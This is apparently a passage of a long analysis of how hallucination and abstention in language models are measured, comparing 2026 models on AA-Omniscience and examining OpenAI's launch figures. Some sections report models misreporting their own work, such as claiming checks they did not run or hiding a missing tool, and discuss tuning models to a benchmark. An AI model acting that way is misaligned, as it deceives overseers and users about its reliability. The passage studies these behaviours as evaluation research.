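| The same, with the agreement check | 55 | 30 | 26 | 17 |
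| Accuracy, told to guess | 71 | 50 | 49 | 46 |

The agreement check lowered every model's accuracy by 3 to 13 points but raised every model's net score, in GPT-5's case from 5 to 28. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check.

The check raised the net score whether or not the prompt stated the penalty, so the penalty alone was enough to make the check worthwhile. Stating the penalty also raised net scores without the check, by 20 points for Grok 4, 13 for GPT-5, 7 for Opus 4.5 and 3 for Gemini, which means the models changed their behaviour to suit the rule. Kalai and colleagues also report that the check helps when there is no penalty and the prompt tells the model to guess. But there they used a different check, which picks the better of two answers and never abstains, so the result is weak evidence about abstention.

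Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37 percent without instructions to 46 percent when the prompt told it to guess, and its gap to GPT-5 shrank from 12 points to 4. As with GPT-5-mini, its score in an ordinary accuracy ranking was lower partly because it declined to answer some questions it could have gotten right.

The models responded much less well to higher penalties. With one exception, they abstained more as the threshold rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by abstaining from every question. Either they overestimated their chance of being right or they didn't apply the rule properly to their estimate.

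### Small models that ignored the threshold

A stated threshold helps only if a model has a usable estimate of p and compares it with t. Moon (2026) tested these requirements separately in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*. The main experiments gave short factual questions to four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each at three stages of post-training.

With the threshold at 0.75, the models abstained on an average of 20 percent of the questions. When Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" to the prompt, the average rose to 91 percent. The models were reacting to the explicit option to abstain, and the threshold made almost no difference: when Moon kept the line and raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points. A test that reported only the 91 percent figure would therefore make the models look much more responsive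 to the scoring rule than they were.

Without the added line, abstention fell by 5.5 points when the threshold rose, although it should have increased. One version of a model made inconsistent decisions on as many as 40 percent of the questions, such as abstaining at a low threshold but answering at a higher one. This could not happen if the model followed the rule and had a fixed estimate of its chance of being right.

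Moon also removed the need to estimate p by including in the prompt an answer and the probability that it was correct. The model only had to decide whether to give the answer. If the answer had an 80 percent chance of being correct, the model should give it at a threshold of 0.5 and withhold it at 0.9. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the average was 0.04. A model that followed the rule loosely, with a gradual change around the right threshold, could score as low as 0.22. So for these models, better estimates of p wouldn't have been enough, because they didn't compare p with the threshold even when the prompt included p.

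One way around this is to apply the threshold outside the model. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was correct, converted the response into a probability using questions with known answers, and withheld every answer whose probability was below the threshold. This guarantees that raising the threshold never produces more answers. At a threshold of 0.5, the method did better than letting the models decide whether to answer. But when Moon fitted the conversion on one set of questions, TriviaQA, and used it on another, PopQA, it did worse at 0.75 than giving the models the option to say "I abstain". The conversion has to suit the questions users will ask, and a developer can't know these in advance.

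Moon's paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher, and its findings shouldn't be applied to frontier models without more evidence. The frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more at higher thresholds. Larger models may also estimate p better. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested GPT-4o on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, with the option to abstain and no stated threshold. GPT-4o abstained more often when its confidence was lower. The researchers measured this confidence separately and adjusted it to match the model's accuracy. At 77 percent confidence, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain, as if the penalty for a wrong answer were about 3.3 points.

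A model with such an estimate may still not follow someone else's threshold. Moon cites an experiment by Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o abstained on 47 percent of questions at a stated threshold of only 10 percent. Moon also cites RiskEval, an experiment in which the abstention rate hardly changed with the penalty.

Kalai and colleagues argue that a model needn't be large to recognize its limits. A small model that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one that knows a little has to estimate its confidence in an answer. They also say that being calibrated takes much less computation than being accurate. The example is reasonable when a model doesn't know the language at all, but Moon's small models show that acting on a confidence estimate can be harder than making one.

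### Whether new scoring would change training

Kalai and colleagues propose that evaluations contribute to hallucinations indirectly, through developers' choices. They concede that there is no direct effect, and a benchmark score isn't a training reward. But developers use benchmark scores throughout a project to choose data, architectures and algorithms, so they tend to keep whatever raises the scores and drop whatever lowers them, which might mean dropping the agreement check.

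This is plausible, but no one has compared the same developer working under two different scoring rules. The reinforcement-learning experiments in the previous section don't test it, because they changed the reward itself. GPT-5-thinking-mini is evidence that accuracy scoring may hinder developers from reducing wrong answers but doesn't prevent it. OpenAI gave up 2 points of accuracy to cut the share of incorrect answers from 75 percent in o4-mini to 26 percent, while accuracy was still the usual headline figure.

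Better scoring also has no effect if developers don't report it. SimpleQA has separated wrong answers from abstentions since 2024, but Kalai and colleagues note that accuracy is often its headline figure, contrary to its creators' intention. They cite Google's announcement of Gemini 3 as an example.

Training a model to obey whatever threshold the prompt states may be harder than training it to be cautious. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo 3, with thresholds in the prompt, but it didn't consistently follow thresholds it hadn't seen. In a later attempt with four thresholds instead of two, the model answered less often as the threshold rose, but it still failed a test that Moon had specified beforehand. According to Moon, other researchers also found that a single model trained on varying penalties responded to them only weakly, whereas separate models, each trained for one penalty,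 did well when the penalty was high. A developer could therefore aim for one sensible penalty, such as 3, instead of a model that adjusts to all of them, but that would lose the main advantage of an open rubric.

### Users who would rather have an answer

A developer might also object that people don't like refusals. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined to answer about half of the SimpleQA questions, and a customer who gets "I don't know" half the time may switch to a product that always answers. Users also rarely state a confidence threshold, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, so a test without one is closer to normal use.

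An open rubric doesn't always favour refusals. When the threshold t is 0, the model should guess, which suits someone solving a crossword. For other uses, OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but don't specify by how much. A developer still has to choose a default threshold, and letting a model always answer amounts to choosing 0.

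How much users lose when a model refuses to answer depends on what it would have said instead. In the retest, GPT-5-mini's extra guesses were right about 9 percent of the time. A user who insisted on answers to those questions would have received about ten false answers for every true one, with no way to tell them apart.

Many people would probably prefer a hedged answer, such as "I'm not sure, but my best guess is 1837". If the year is wrong, SimpleQA counts this as incorrect despite the hedge. Kalai and colleagues admit that three categories (correct, incorrect and abstained) are too few, and that tests should ideally handle hedged answers. Penalizing hedged and confident errors equally gives developers no reason to train models to hedge.

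## Gemini, Grok and GPT-6 Astra: hallucination rates cut within one model generation

After GPT-5-thinking-mini came out, Google, xAI and OpenAI also released leading models that guess much less than the ones they replaced, sometimes only a few months after those models. On AA-Omniscience, the new models gave at most about half as many wrong answers as their predecessors, even though some answered hardly any more questions correctly. Anthropic's models moved in the opposite direction for part of 2026.

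In the table, an asterisk marks a figure calculated from published figures. The original question set is v1 and the revised one is v1.1. Brackets give the version of the Intelligence Index.

| Model | Questions | Accuracy | Incorrect share | Hallucination rate | Net score | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | v1 | 39% | 39%* | 64% | 1 | 42* (4.0) |
| Grok 4.20 | v1 | 39–45%* | 12–13%* | 22% | 26–33* | 48 (4.0) |
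| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | v1 | 54% | 41%* | 88% | 13 | 48 (4.0) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | v1 | 55% | 22%* | 50% | 33 | 57 (4.0) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | v1 | 58%* | 38%* | 92% | 20* | 61 (4.1.1) |
| GPT-6 Astra | v1 | 62%* | 19%* | 51% | 43 | 61 (4.1.1) |
| Claude Opus 5 | v1 | 61% | 24%* | 62%* | 37 | 63 (4.1.1) |
| Claude Fable 5 | v1 | 65% | 22%* | 64% | 43 | 62 (4.1.1) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1 | 67% | 24%* | 73% | 43* | 66 (4.1.1) |
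| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1.1 | 68% | 22%* | 69%* | 46 | 49 (5.0) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | v1.1 | 65–66%* | 17–18%* | 49–53%* | 48 | 58 (5.0) |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1 | 59%* | 5%* | 11% | 54 | 59 (5.0) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | v1.1 | at most 49%* | 2–4%* | 4% | at most 46* | 50 (5.0) |

### GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5.5 and an even higher hallucination rate, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026). GPT-6 Astra followed two months later. Sol and Astra both scored 61 on version 4.1.1 of the index, but Astra's hallucination rate was 51 percent, down from Sol's 92, and its accuracy was 4 points higher (Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026)).

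Astra's accuracy follows from its hallucination rate and its net score of 43. It comes to about 62 percent, which puts Sol at about 58. Per 100 questions, Astra therefore gave 4 more right answers and 19 fewer wrong ones, and about 15 more of its responses were partly correct or contained no answer. (The net score is for the xhigh effort setting and the rate for max, but this matters little. If Astra's accuracy were anywhere between 55 and 65 percent, the fall in wrong answers would be between 18 and 22.)

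Astra's gain came partly from knowing more, but mostly from abstaining more often. If it had guessed as readily as Sol, its extra knowledge would have prevented fewer than 4 of those 19 wrong answers.

Astra and Sol have equal index scores, but their results on individual tests differ. Under the weights used at the time, Astra's AA-Omniscience results added about 2 points more to its index score than Sol's did, so Astra did slightly worse than Sol on the other tests combined. Artificial Analysis reports that Astra scored about 80 Elo points lower on GDPval-AA, the test of occupational tasks, and 2 to 3 points lower in customer support, scientific programming and reading long documents. Astra scored 6 points higher on Humanity's Last Exam. These results don't show whether greater caution caused any of the losses.

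### Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro

Gemini 3 Pro took first place on net score in November 2025 because it answered more questions correctly than its rivals. Its accuracy was 14 points above that of Grok 4, the previous leader on that measure, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. But its hallucination rate was 88 percent, compared with 48 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

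Gemini 3.1 Pro cut the hallucination rate to 50 percent with about the same accuracy as Gemini 3 Pro. In March 2026, Artificial Analysis listed the two models' accuracy as 56 and 55 percent, though Gemini 3 Pro's earlier figure was 54. Wrong answers fell from about 41 per 100 questions to 22, and the net score rose from 13 to 33, almost entirely because the newer model declined to answer more often.

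The index score also rose 9 points, from the 48 reported in *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* to 57. With the weights of version 4.1, a 38-point cut in the hallucination rate would add only about 1.5 index points, so most of the rise must have come from other abilities.

Google's newer model recalls about as many facts as its predecessor but guesses far less, so the two probably differ mainly in their training after pretraining. Artificial Analysis (2026) finds that accuracy on this test generally rises with model size among open models, which fits the view that models acquire most of their facts in pretraining. Google may also have changed how it runs the model, for example by adding an agreement check like the one Kalai and colleagues tested, which requires no training.

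### Grok 4.20's record

In March 2026, xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 48 on the index, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, which shared the lead at 57. But Grok's hallucination rate of 22 percent was the lowest Artificial Analysis had recorded, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin*. By late April, Artificial Analysis listed a second version of the model at 17 percent.

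(In March the benchmark's page also showed 0 percent for Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude 4 Opus. Artificial Analysis had measured 48 percent for Claude 4.1 Opus at launch, and neither model was among the three lowest in April, so the zeros were probably an error.)

Other published results imply that Grok 4.20's accuracy was at most about 45 percent. With its hallucination rate of 22 percent, a higher accuracy would have given it a net score above Gemini 3.1 Pro's 33, which was the highest until June. Grok 4's accuracy was 39 percent. If Grok 4.20 was at least as accurate, it gained at most 6 points and gave 12 or 13 wrong answers per 100 questions, a third as many as Grok 4. Its abstentions and partly correct answers together roughly doubled, from 22 to at least 43 per 100 questions. The increase was again mostly in abstentions.

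Grok 4.20 gave fewer wrong answers than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but also fewer right ones. Grok was the better choice for looking up facts only for people who thought a wrong answer did more harm than a right answer did good. The break-even ratio of harm to good was somewhere between 1 and 2. Gemini was the stronger model for coding and most other work covered by the index.

### Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon

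Reports conflict on the hallucination rate of Gemini 4 Carbon. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, attributes a rate of 4.2 percent on AA-Omniscience v1.1 to Carbon, but Artificial Analysis lists Carbon at 11 percent and Gemini 4 Argon at 4 percent. Voss has most likely given Argon's result to the wrong model. The article, dated 13 November, also calls Carbon unreleased, although Artificial Analysis had ranked it first on the index in October and Google DeepMind describes it as available. The correct figure for Carbon is 11 percent. (OpenAI's own figure for GPT-6 Astra, from a different test, happens to be 4.2 percent as well.)

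Voss adds that the rate was the lowest among models that answered at least 45 percent of the questions correctly. If this also refers to Argon, its accuracy was between 45 and 49 percent and it gave about 2 wrong answers per 100 questions. But Voss treats the rates as shares of all questions and writes that Grok 4.20 hallucinated on roughly 22 percent of them, when the better estimate is 12 or 13 percent.

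Gemini 3.1 Pro and these models were tested on different editions of the test, but the change of edition seems to have moved hallucination rates only a little. Command A+, which Artificial Analysis listed at 14 percent in August, is still at 14 percent on v1.1, and Claude Fable 5.1 fell by about 4 points. Google's model fell from 50 percent to 4 or 11 percent, a drop far too large for the new questions to explain.

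Argon achieved its low hallucination rate by abstaining. Its accuracy was no higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro's and probably several points lower, though v1.1 is a slightly harder test. Carbon gave about 4 more right answers per 100 questions than Gemini 3.1 Pro and 17 fewer wrong ones. As with Astra, most of the drop in wrong answers came from abstaining.

Carbon also got at least 10 more questions right than Argon, but gave 2 or 3 more wrong answers. Carbon is therefore the better choice unless a wrong answer does at least about four times as much harm as a right answer does good. About 7 percent of the answers Carbon gave were wrong, compared with about 21 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 24 percent for Claude Fable 5.1.

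### Claude models that answered more often

Anthropic's summer releases guessed more than the models before them. Claude Opus 5 had a higher hallucination rate than Opus 4.8 because it tended to answer even when uncertain, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*.

Claude Fable 5.1 went a little further in September, attempting 93.4 percent of the questions. Its accuracy rose from Fable 5's 65.4 percent to 67.2, while its hallucination rate rose from 63.6 percent to 72.6 (Artificial Analysis). It gave about 1.8 more right answers per 100 questions than Fable 5 and about 1.8 more wrong ones, so its net score stayed level. Fable 5 may have been able to produce some of those extra right answers too, but withheld them because its confidence was too low. Fable 5.1 still scored four points higher than Fable 5 on the index because of its gains elsewhere.

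Most of Claude Opus 5.5's improvement, by contrast, appears to come from greater knowledge. Opus 5 gave about 24 wrong answers per 100 questions, and Opus 5.5 gave 17 or 18. Right answers rose by 4 or 5 per 100, while abstentions and partly correct answers together rose by only about 2. This comparison calls for caution because Opus 5.5 took a newer edition of the test.

Some of the Claude results also come from more than one model. When Anthropic's safety checks flag a request, its service sends it to another Claude model, and Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with this feature on. The service rerouted about 8 percent of Fable 5's tasks across the index to Opus 4.8, mostly science questions, including some from AA-Omniscience. Opus 4.8 guessed less than Fable 5, so the rerouting may have slightly lowered Fable 5's measured hallucination rate.

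A published hallucination rate can also change without any change to the model. In June, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* gave Fable 5's rate as 55 percent, almost 9 points below the September figure. Its June accuracy, calculated from its net score of 40, was about 61 percent, 4 points lower than in September. The most likely cause is the new grader that Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced in August, which seems to have counted more of the model's responses as definite answers, both right and wrong. Opus 5's rate also rose, from 50 percent in July to about 62 percent based on August's figures.

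The two changes nearly cancel out in the index, which is consistent with the new graders' small effect on most index scores. But they make it unwise to compare a hallucination rate from before August with one from afterwards if the gap is only about 10 points. The comparison of Gemini 3 Pro with 3.1 Pro uses only rates from before the change, and the comparison of Sol with Astra uses only rates from after it.

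### What developers disclose about training

Google has disclosed little that would explain its results. It didn't publish the training methods of Gemini 3 Pro, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*. Google DeepMind's page for Gemini 4 describes safeguards against misuse, hidden malicious instructions and misaligned behaviour, but doesn't mention hallucination or training a model to abstain. In *Google refuses to disclose Gemini 3.5 Flash hallucination rates, raising transparency concerns*, Werth criticizes the company for withholding that model's figures when OpenAI and Anthropic publish such metrics.

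The reports on the other models describe how their answers changed but not the training changes behind this. The Decoder covers Grok 4.20's variants and prices but includes no explanation from xAI for the model's low hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis also gives no cause for the changes in Astra or the Claude models.

One possible cause of the drop is that Google or OpenAI rewarded their models for declining unanswerable questions, much as Shi and colleagues did with small models, but on a larger scale. This is a guess based on the results.

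### Tuning to the test

Developers have a reason to target AA-Omniscience in particular. Google DeepMind puts the Intelligence Index in the first row of its comparison table, and Carbon's one-point lead over Opus 5.5 there probably comes from the hallucination component. A developer could train a model on the benchmark's questions, train it to abstain on similar questions, or test several versions and release the highest-scoring one.

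A model that had trained on the public questions should do better on them than on the private ones. Artificial Analysis reports close agreement between the two sets (a correlation of 0.991 across 86 models), which it measured when it launched v1.1 with a new public sample. Those models would have had no chance to train on that sample, so the agreement mainly shows that the public questions are about as hard as the private ones. This makes it a useful baseline for later models.

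Even then, a high correlation across many models could hide cheating by one of them. If the 86 net scores have a standard deviation of 30 points, a correlation of 0.991 leaves a typical deviation of 30 × √(1 − 0.991²), or about 4 points, from the line relating public to private scores. A model that had gained 4 points by memorizing public questions wouldn't stand out.

Artificial Analysis removed the old public questions for v1.1, which provides a better test of memorization. A model that had memorized them would have lost points, and a few models' scores did fall much further than the rest. But the firm also removed questions that had become too easy, which could explain those drops too. Fable 5.1's net score rose, so it doesn't seem to have depended on the old questions.

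Comparing public and private questions can't detect the second kind of tuning, because both sets have the same format, prompt and grader. A model trained to abstain on short factual questions would improve equally on both. Such training is a real improvement if the model also abstains in ordinary use. It is less valuable if the model abstains only when a prompt resembles the one in Jackson and colleagues, which states that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Users rarely write this, and wording can matter a great deal. Moon's small models abstained far more once the prompt offered the option. Running the same questions without the instruction would show how much of Argon's and Carbon's abstention depends on it.

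Whatever Google trained it on, Carbon is good at separating the questions it can answer correctly from those it can't, at least on this set. It got 59 right and 5 wrong, while Gemini 3.1 Pro got 55 right and 22 wrong. If Gemini 3.1 Pro had refused questions at random until only 5 wrong answers were left, it would have kept only about 12 of its right ones.

A test with a different format would be stronger evidence that this ability carries over. Artificial Analysis runs a version of the Legal Agent Benchmark from Harvey, a legal AI company, in which models produce legal documents from source files. A document with a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other criterion, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Practice at abstaining on short questions should not help a model much with this task. If Carbon and Argon also made up little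 in these documents, their low hallucination rates would be unlikely to come from tuning to AA-Omniscience.

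## GPT-6 Astra: 4.2 percent by OpenAI's test and 51 percent by Artificial Analysis

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it reported a hallucination rate of 4.2 percent, compared with 12.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 51 percent for Astra and 92 percent for Sol. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* gave both pairs of figures in one sentence as if they measured the same thing, and The Next Web (2026) reported the fall from 12.2 to 4.2 percent without explaining what OpenAI had counted.

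Harder questions and a smaller denominator could account for a gap of this size. But OpenAI's figure may not concern factual questions at all.

### What OpenAI disclosed

The launch page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, lists the two figures in a row labelled "Internal hallucination benchmark (lower is better)". OpenAI doesn't say there which prompts it used, how many there were, whether the model could search the web, who graded the answers, or what the percentage is a share of. It gives no scores for other companies' models.

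The row is in the page's alignment table, among tests of whether the model gets around restrictions or attacks systems outside its task. In the text above, OpenAI describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation", which counts the model's misleading claims about its own capabilities. A model that can't send email but claims to have sent one would presumably fail. OpenAI says in one evaluation Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misdescribe what it can do, which is close to the ratio of 12.2 to 4.2, or 2.9.

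So the 4.2 percent probably measures how often the model makes false claims about itself, not about court cases or drug doses. This is an inference from the ratio and the row's position, because OpenAI never connects the two.

Two related tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) fit less well. In one, coding tasks give the model an incentive to misreport its work, for example by claiming a check it didn't do. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol misreported its work four times as often as Astra. In the other, the task calls for a web search but the search tool is unavailable, and Sol failed to disclose this ten times as often as Astra.

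The card also reports a test of factual errors, which is closer to what Artificial Analysis measures. OpenAI took ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error, removed identifying details and had the new models respond. It counted how often the responses contained any factual error and how often they repeated the flagged one. Astra did substantially better than Sol on both measures, especially at the fastest settings with the least reasoning.

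The 4.2 percent probably doesn't come from this test either. OpenAI expects error rates on flagged conversations to be much higher than in normal use. AIgazine reports that the earlier GPT-5.2 made at least one major error in 5.8 percent of responses to prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations. A rate of 4.2 percent on conversations chosen because a model had failed them would be remarkably low, though models have improved since.

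The table compares what OpenAI disclosed about the launch figure and the flagged conversations with AA-Omniscience as it was in September.

| | Launch figure (4.2%) | Flagged conversations | AA-Omniscience (51%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Not disclosed | ChatGPT conversations with a user-reported error | Short factual questions, filtered for difficulty |
| Number of prompts | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 6,000 |
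| What counts as an error | Probably a false claim about the model itself | Any factual error, or the reported one again | An answer that conflicts with the reference answer |
| Denominator | Not disclosed | All responses | Responses that were not correct |
| Web search for the model | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Off |
| Grader | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | A language model |

The launch row for Astra has none of the detail about testing that OpenAI had given a month earlier. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), about the August update of that model, described three sets of prompts: conversations that depend heavily on facts, conversations flagged by users, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. A language model with web access looked for errors, and OpenAI reported both the share of claims that contained an error and the share of responses with at least one.

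### Everyday questions and hard ones

Even if the 4.2 percent did count factual errors, it could be compatible with a rate of 51 percent. Suppose a model is asked 1,000 everyday questions and 1,000 hard ones. In both sets, it gives a wrong answer to about half of the questions it doesn't get right. These numbers are invented, though those for the hard set roughly match Astra's results on AA-Omniscience.

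| | Everyday questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 920 | 620 |
| Incorrect | 41 | 194 |
| Partly correct or not attempted | 39 | 186 |
| Incorrect share | 4.1% | 19.4% |
| Hallucination rate as Artificial Analysis defines it | 51% | 51% |

When the model can't answer a question correctly, it guesses equally often in both sets. A developer who tests everyday questions and divides the wrong answers by all questions gets 4.1 percent. Switching to hard questions raises this to 19.4 percent, because there are more the model can't answer. Using Artificial Analysis' denominator for the hard questions raises it to 51 percent, though the number of wrong answers stays the same.

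The more useful figure depends on what a person asks. If one question in twenty is hard, about 4.9 percent of the answers will be wrong, and a fifth of those errors will come from the hard questions. A lawyer or engineer who mainly asks about obscure details should expect an error rate closer to 19 percent.

None of the tests in the previous table measures the hallucination rate in ordinary use. AA-Omniscience is deliberately difficult. OpenAI warns against reading the results on flagged conversations as production rates, and it doesn't disclose the prompts behind the launch figure. The first of the three prompt sets in the August document comes closer because it represents real ChatGPT conversations, but only those that depend heavily on facts.

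### GPT-5.5's claims improved more than its answers

OpenAI's results for GPT-5.5 differ greatly depending on whether errors are counted by claim or by response. On flagged conversations, the model's individual claims were 23 percent more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's. BB.LV's *GPT-5.5 at the Top of the AI Rankings* also reports that factual errors in responses fell by only 3 percent. This most likely refers to the share of responses with at least one error, which OpenAI also measures.

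The 23 percent seems more likely to be a fall in the share of incorrect claims than a rise in the chance that a claim was correct. If it were the latter, at most about 81 percent of GPT-5.4's claims could have been correct, since a 23 percent rise from 81 percent reaches about 100 percent.

On that reading, both results hold if GPT-5.5 makes more claims per answer. If a response contains n claims and each has an independent chance e of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is

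1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

Suppose GPT-5.4 makes 20 claims per answer and 4 percent of them are wrong. Then about 55.8 percent of its answers contain an error. If GPT-5.5 makes 25 claims per answer and its error rate is 23 percent lower, at 3.08 percent, then about 54.3 percent of its answers contain an error, which is 3 percent fewer. The average number of false claims per answer also falls only slightly, from 0.80 to 0.77.

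A person reading GPT-5.5's longer answers would therefore learn more but run into almost as many errors. That may suit someone who wants a broad overview, but the new model is hardly an improvement for someone who must discard a whole document over one false statement.

Fewer errors per bad answer could also explain the difference. If GPT-5.4 averaged four errors in a bad answer and GPT-5.5 averaged three, the share of wrong claims would fall by a quarter even if answers stayed the same length and just as many contained an error. To separate this explanation from longer answers, a reader would need the average number of claims per answer as well as the two percentages.

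One model can also appear much more reliable than another if its errors are counted per claim and the other's per response. AIgazine reports that GPT-5.2 got 0.8 percent of its claims wrong but made a major error in 5.8 percent of its responses, and a company could truthfully advertise either rate.

### How much it matters that both tests favour Astra

Astra beat Sol on both OpenAI's benchmark and AA-Omniscience. Different organizations ran the two tests, so if both counted factual errors, the results would be good evidence that Astra makes fewer of them than Sol. They would be weaker evidence of how much Astra improved, because the rate on OpenAI's benchmark fell by about two thirds, while the incorrect share on AA-Omniscience fell by about half.

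If OpenAI counted false claims the model made about itself, its result doesn't confirm Artificial Analysis's. A model can learn to stop falsely claiming it ran a test and still invent the date of a court ruling. Astra would then have improved at two kinds of honesty, perhaps for the same reason, but only one test would support each improvement.

The flagged conversations are the better comparison because they do concern facts, but the way OpenAI selected them may favour newer models. For example, two equally reliable models might each make an error in 10 of 100 conversations, mostly different ones. Users of the older model flag its 10 errors. When a tester reruns those 10 conversations, the older model might repeat 6 of its errors, while the newer one makes an error in only 3. The newer model then looks twice as reliable because the test used only conversations in which the older one had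 failed. OpenAI doesn't say whether users had flagged errors by Sol, so it's unclear whether this affects the comparison with Astra. It could affect the comparison of GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 in the same way.

The two organizations' tests don't always show similar results. In August, OpenAI reported that the updated Sol made roughly 60 percent fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on all three prompt sets. On AA-Omniscience, Sol and GPT-5.5 gave about the same number of wrong answers, though Artificial Analysis had tested other versions of both models, so the two findings are compatible. They suggest that a large improvement in ChatGPT conversations may not show up on a test of obscure facts, which makes Astra's improvement on both a little more convincing.

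Sol was also an easy model to beat, because its hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience was even higher than GPT-5.5's. Buyers therefore can't use OpenAI's comparison with its own previous model to judge Astra against Claude or Gemini.

### From 4.2 to 2.0 and back

The launch figure also changed twice within about a day. In the *Fortune* article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) traced the changes through archived copies of the launch page. OpenAI first published the page shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on 3 September, then took it down and put it back up later that afternoon. The company wouldn't say why, but said the reason was unrelated to the benchmark figures.

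Astra's rate was 4.2 percent in the copies from 2:23 to 3:11 p.m. In the copy from 5:20 p.m., when most readers could finally open the page, Astra's rate was 2 percent and Sol's had fallen from 12.2 to 9.4 percent. By the time Forlini's article appeared on the evening of 4 September, OpenAI had restored the figures of 4.2 and 12.2 percent.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations have "noise within a few percentage points", depending on the version of the model, the software around it and the particular run. The spokesperson said the company had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of how the available models perform.

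That explanation is reasonable for a score that moves from 60 percent to 62, but it is less reassuring for a rate of 4.2 percent, which a two-point change roughly halves. Sol hallucinated 2.9 times as often as Astra in the first figures and 4.7 times as often in the revised ones, although the gap between them shrank from 8 points to 7.4. Both models' rates fell by similar amounts, which suggests that OpenAI changed something in the test that affected both, such as the grader or the settings. The spokesperson's statement doesn't identify the change or explain why OpenAI reversed it.

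Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, AI researchers at Stanford, raised the possibility of benchmaxxing. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes this as re-running evaluations under different conditions until the score improves. Reuel and Hardy told Forlini that a company can do this very quickly and that it helps with marketing. They also complained that the system card has "barely any details" about the internal hallucination benchmark, not even the number of test items.

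There is little evidence that OpenAI deliberately manipulated the hallucination figure. It went back to the less flattering number, and the revision had also improved Sol's score. Some of the other revisions on the page helped a rival. For example, two Claude models' scores on a health benchmark rose by between one and two points. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that such shifts are common in the last days before a launch because the model version, its settings and the grading are still changing. He wants companies to report what changed whenever they revise a score.

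OpenAI has explained differences in other scores, but the hallucination row on the launch page has no such note. In the system card's change log, OpenAI wrote on 22 September that it had corrected Astra's health scores because it had misconfigured the test. A reader who finds a score of 63.4 on the launch page and 64.7 in the card can therefore guess why they differ. OpenAI also added a footnote to the launch page explaining that one of Sol's cybersecurity scores was 5.5 percent because of a limit on the number of turns, and 11.5 percent when the model ran into fewer limits.

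### Checking a developer's own figure

Of the details OpenAI omitted, the number of test items is the easiest to supply. If OpenAI used 500 items, Astra hallucinated on 21 and Sol on 61, a difference that chance would almost never produce between equally reliable models. All four published rates correspond to whole numbers of items out of 500, though this may be a coincidence. With 100 items, the counts would be about 4 and 12, and chance would be a much more plausible explanation for the difference.

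Readers also need the number of abstentions, because a model could get a rate of 4.2 percent by knowing a lot or by rarely answering. If OpenAI published the same four counts as AA-Omniscience, anyone could calculate the measure they preferred. For long answers, the equivalent figures are the number of claims, the number of false claims, and the share of answers with at least one false claim.

OpenAI says the scores on its launch page are "the maximum at any effort", which for most tests means the best result from several levels of reasoning effort. For hallucination rates, where lower is better, "maximum" could mean either the highest rate or the lowest. If it means the lowest, a customer who uses a different effort level may see more hallucinations than the page suggests. OpenAI also says that it ran its tests in its research environment or through its API, and that ChatGPT may give slightly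 different results because its instructions and tools differ.

OpenAI has a good reason not to publish the flagged conversations, because they come from real users. It could still release invented examples with the grader's instructions and verdicts, which would show whether the launch figure counts false facts or false claims about the model. It could also let an outside organization run the test on Claude and Gemini as well as its own models.

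## HalluHard, Vectara and FACTS: hallucination when sources are available

AA-Omniscience and SimpleQA test models without web access, but the products most people use can search the web. A model that can look up a fact doesn't need to recall it, so a high hallucination rate on these benchmarks might matter little in practice.

For short questions, this objection is largely right. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5-thinking gets 95.1 percent on SimpleQA with web search. Without search, o3 got 49 percent. About 3 percent of SimpleQA's answers are probably wrong, so little room is left for improvement.

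*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) found that models made an average of three to five searches to answer a short question asking for one fact. But a legal memo may contain forty statements, and checking them all at that rate would take more than a hundred searches. A model therefore has to choose which statements to look up, and it can only choose well if it has some sense of which facts it doesn't know.

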